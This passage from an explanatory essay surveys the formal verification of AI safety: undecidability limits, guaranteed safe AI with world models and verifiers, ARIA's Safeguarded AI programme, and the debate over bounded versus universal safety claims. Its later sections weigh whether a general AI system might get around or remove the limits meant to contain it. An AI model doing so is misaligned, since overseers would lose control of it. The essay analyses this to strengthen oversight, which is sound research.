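They could avoid the dispute by certifying a claim about the leaflets, such as "at most 1 in 100 exaggerates a risk", which both would agree is false. But a claim about leaflets does not cover how the model would behave if the office later asked it to answer telephone calls.

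The office could instead state in the certificate that its choice determines the goal. Readers would then know how to understand the certificate, but this wouldn't show that Ben's theory is right. Two regulators who chose different theories could still issue certificates that appear to contradict each other.

### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can verify a general AI system. Many of their arguments use Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, which concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

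No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete a payroll file. Given any program P, we can write another program, Q, that runs P in a sealed simulation and deletes the payroll file exactly when P finishes. By checking Q, we could therefore find out whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends this reasoning to different kinds of environment. In open-ended environments, safety is undecidable. It remains undecidable if the claim is limited to finite environments but has to cover all of them, because of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a result in logic. A claim about one bounded environment can be checked in principle, but the check may take far too long. An environment with 50 on-off settings has about 10¹⁵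 combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 36 years to try them all.

The paper concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once for sufficiently general systems. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. The paper also argues that although a verifier can check a general system at one instant, no algorithm can extend that check to cover the changes the system makes to itself.

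*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on verification from a different argument. A formal system can handle only a limited amount of information, and some individual cases contain more than that. Faster computers wouldn't remove this limit.

These theorems don't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. A program that only prints today's date will never delete the payroll file, and anyone can check this. A verifier can also be incomplete, returning "unknown" in difficult cases. If developers deploy only what it approves, they will reject some safe systems, but they won't have to accept unsafe ones. Programmers already accept this tradeoff when a compiler rejects correct code because it can't check the types. The same rule could apply to a self-modifying system, with each change taking effect only after the verifier approves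 the new version.

Developers can also build systems that are easier to check. The firm can't prove what its coding agent will try to do, but it can put a short program between the agent and the repositories that blocks any command outside the agent's own branch. Proving that this program works is ordinary software verification, and the proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

### Guaranteed safe AI

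Guaranteed safe AI applies this idea much more ambitiously. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as having three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

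The definition doesn't mention the system's goals, so the proof can succeed even if nobody can interpret the system. Anna and Ben could therefore both accept it. But they may disagree again when a specification includes a word such as "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world.

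Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. At level 4, the model has been proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. They think this might suit a sensor but would be impossible for social phenomena. At the lower levels, the guarantee is an environment-indexed claim whose class is all the worlds the model allows.

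The model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. That is enough if the proof holds for every temperature below 50. Similarly, a model can list everything a person might do without assigning each action a probability. The verifier then has to show that the system meets its specification whichever action the person chooses.

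Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about a simplified model aren't guarantees about the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach has only moved the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would prefer that researchers work directly on what could go wrong.

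Good predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to rely on. A model of a power grid could predict almost every hour of the year correctly but miss the hour when the grid fails. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) describes how errors in a model's observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the proof covers for *n* steps will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent after 10,000. This supports Dickson's prediction that any guarantees will cover only short periods.

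The defenders reply that short guarantees are still useful. A system could run for a limited time and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless a verifier approved it again. But new proofs every 1,000 steps wouldn't improve the odds above unless people also found and corrected errors in the model. Runtime monitors, which compare the model's predictions with what happens, could help, though they can't detect a change that never shows up in the data.

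The defenders also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage over test results whose assumptions nobody has written down. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, where people couldn't audit it.

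Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. It began in 2024, aiming to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme had also moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, because general models were improving faster than expected.

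Safeguarded AI's first focus is now cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. A firewall is a promising choice because it handles data in known formats, which makes its environment much easier to describe than a chatbot's. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point, although Ammann thinks better tools can help with the auditing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, with measurable errors, but this is still mostly a research plan.

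### Claims for every environment or only for some

Some researchers think that a powerful general system needs a safety claim that covers every environment it could reach. Such a system may meet situations that nobody listed, or get around the limits meant to keep it within the environments the claim covers. If one failure could make recovery impossible, evidence about all the other situations isn't enough. Yampolskiy accepts this standard and concludes that nobody can meet it. According to *Why They Disagree*, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.

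Others reply that engineers have never had guarantees of this kind. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is safe in all situations, and that researchers should aim for claims that outsiders can check and dispute. He compares this to clinical trials, which can't include every sort of patient but still make claims about medicines more reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this without having to prove that a bridge would stand under any load. But an AI system, unlike a bridge, might seek out conditions beyond those it was designed for.

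The disagreement is partly about whether people can keep a system inside its environment class and recover if it leaves. They probably can for the coding agent, because a separate program controls its permissions and engineers can undo a bad change. In that case a bounded claim is useful, and if the firm waited for a universal one, it would give up a tool it can use safely.

If a system could remove its own limits, a bounded claim would depend on the system's choosing not to, which is what the verifier was supposed to establish. A universal claim would be better, but it may not be available. Without either a universal claim or limits that the system can't remove, a verifier should refuse to certify the system. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop pushing AI forward as fast as they can. Barak would rather extend the range of deployments gradually and learn from the failures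 at each stage.
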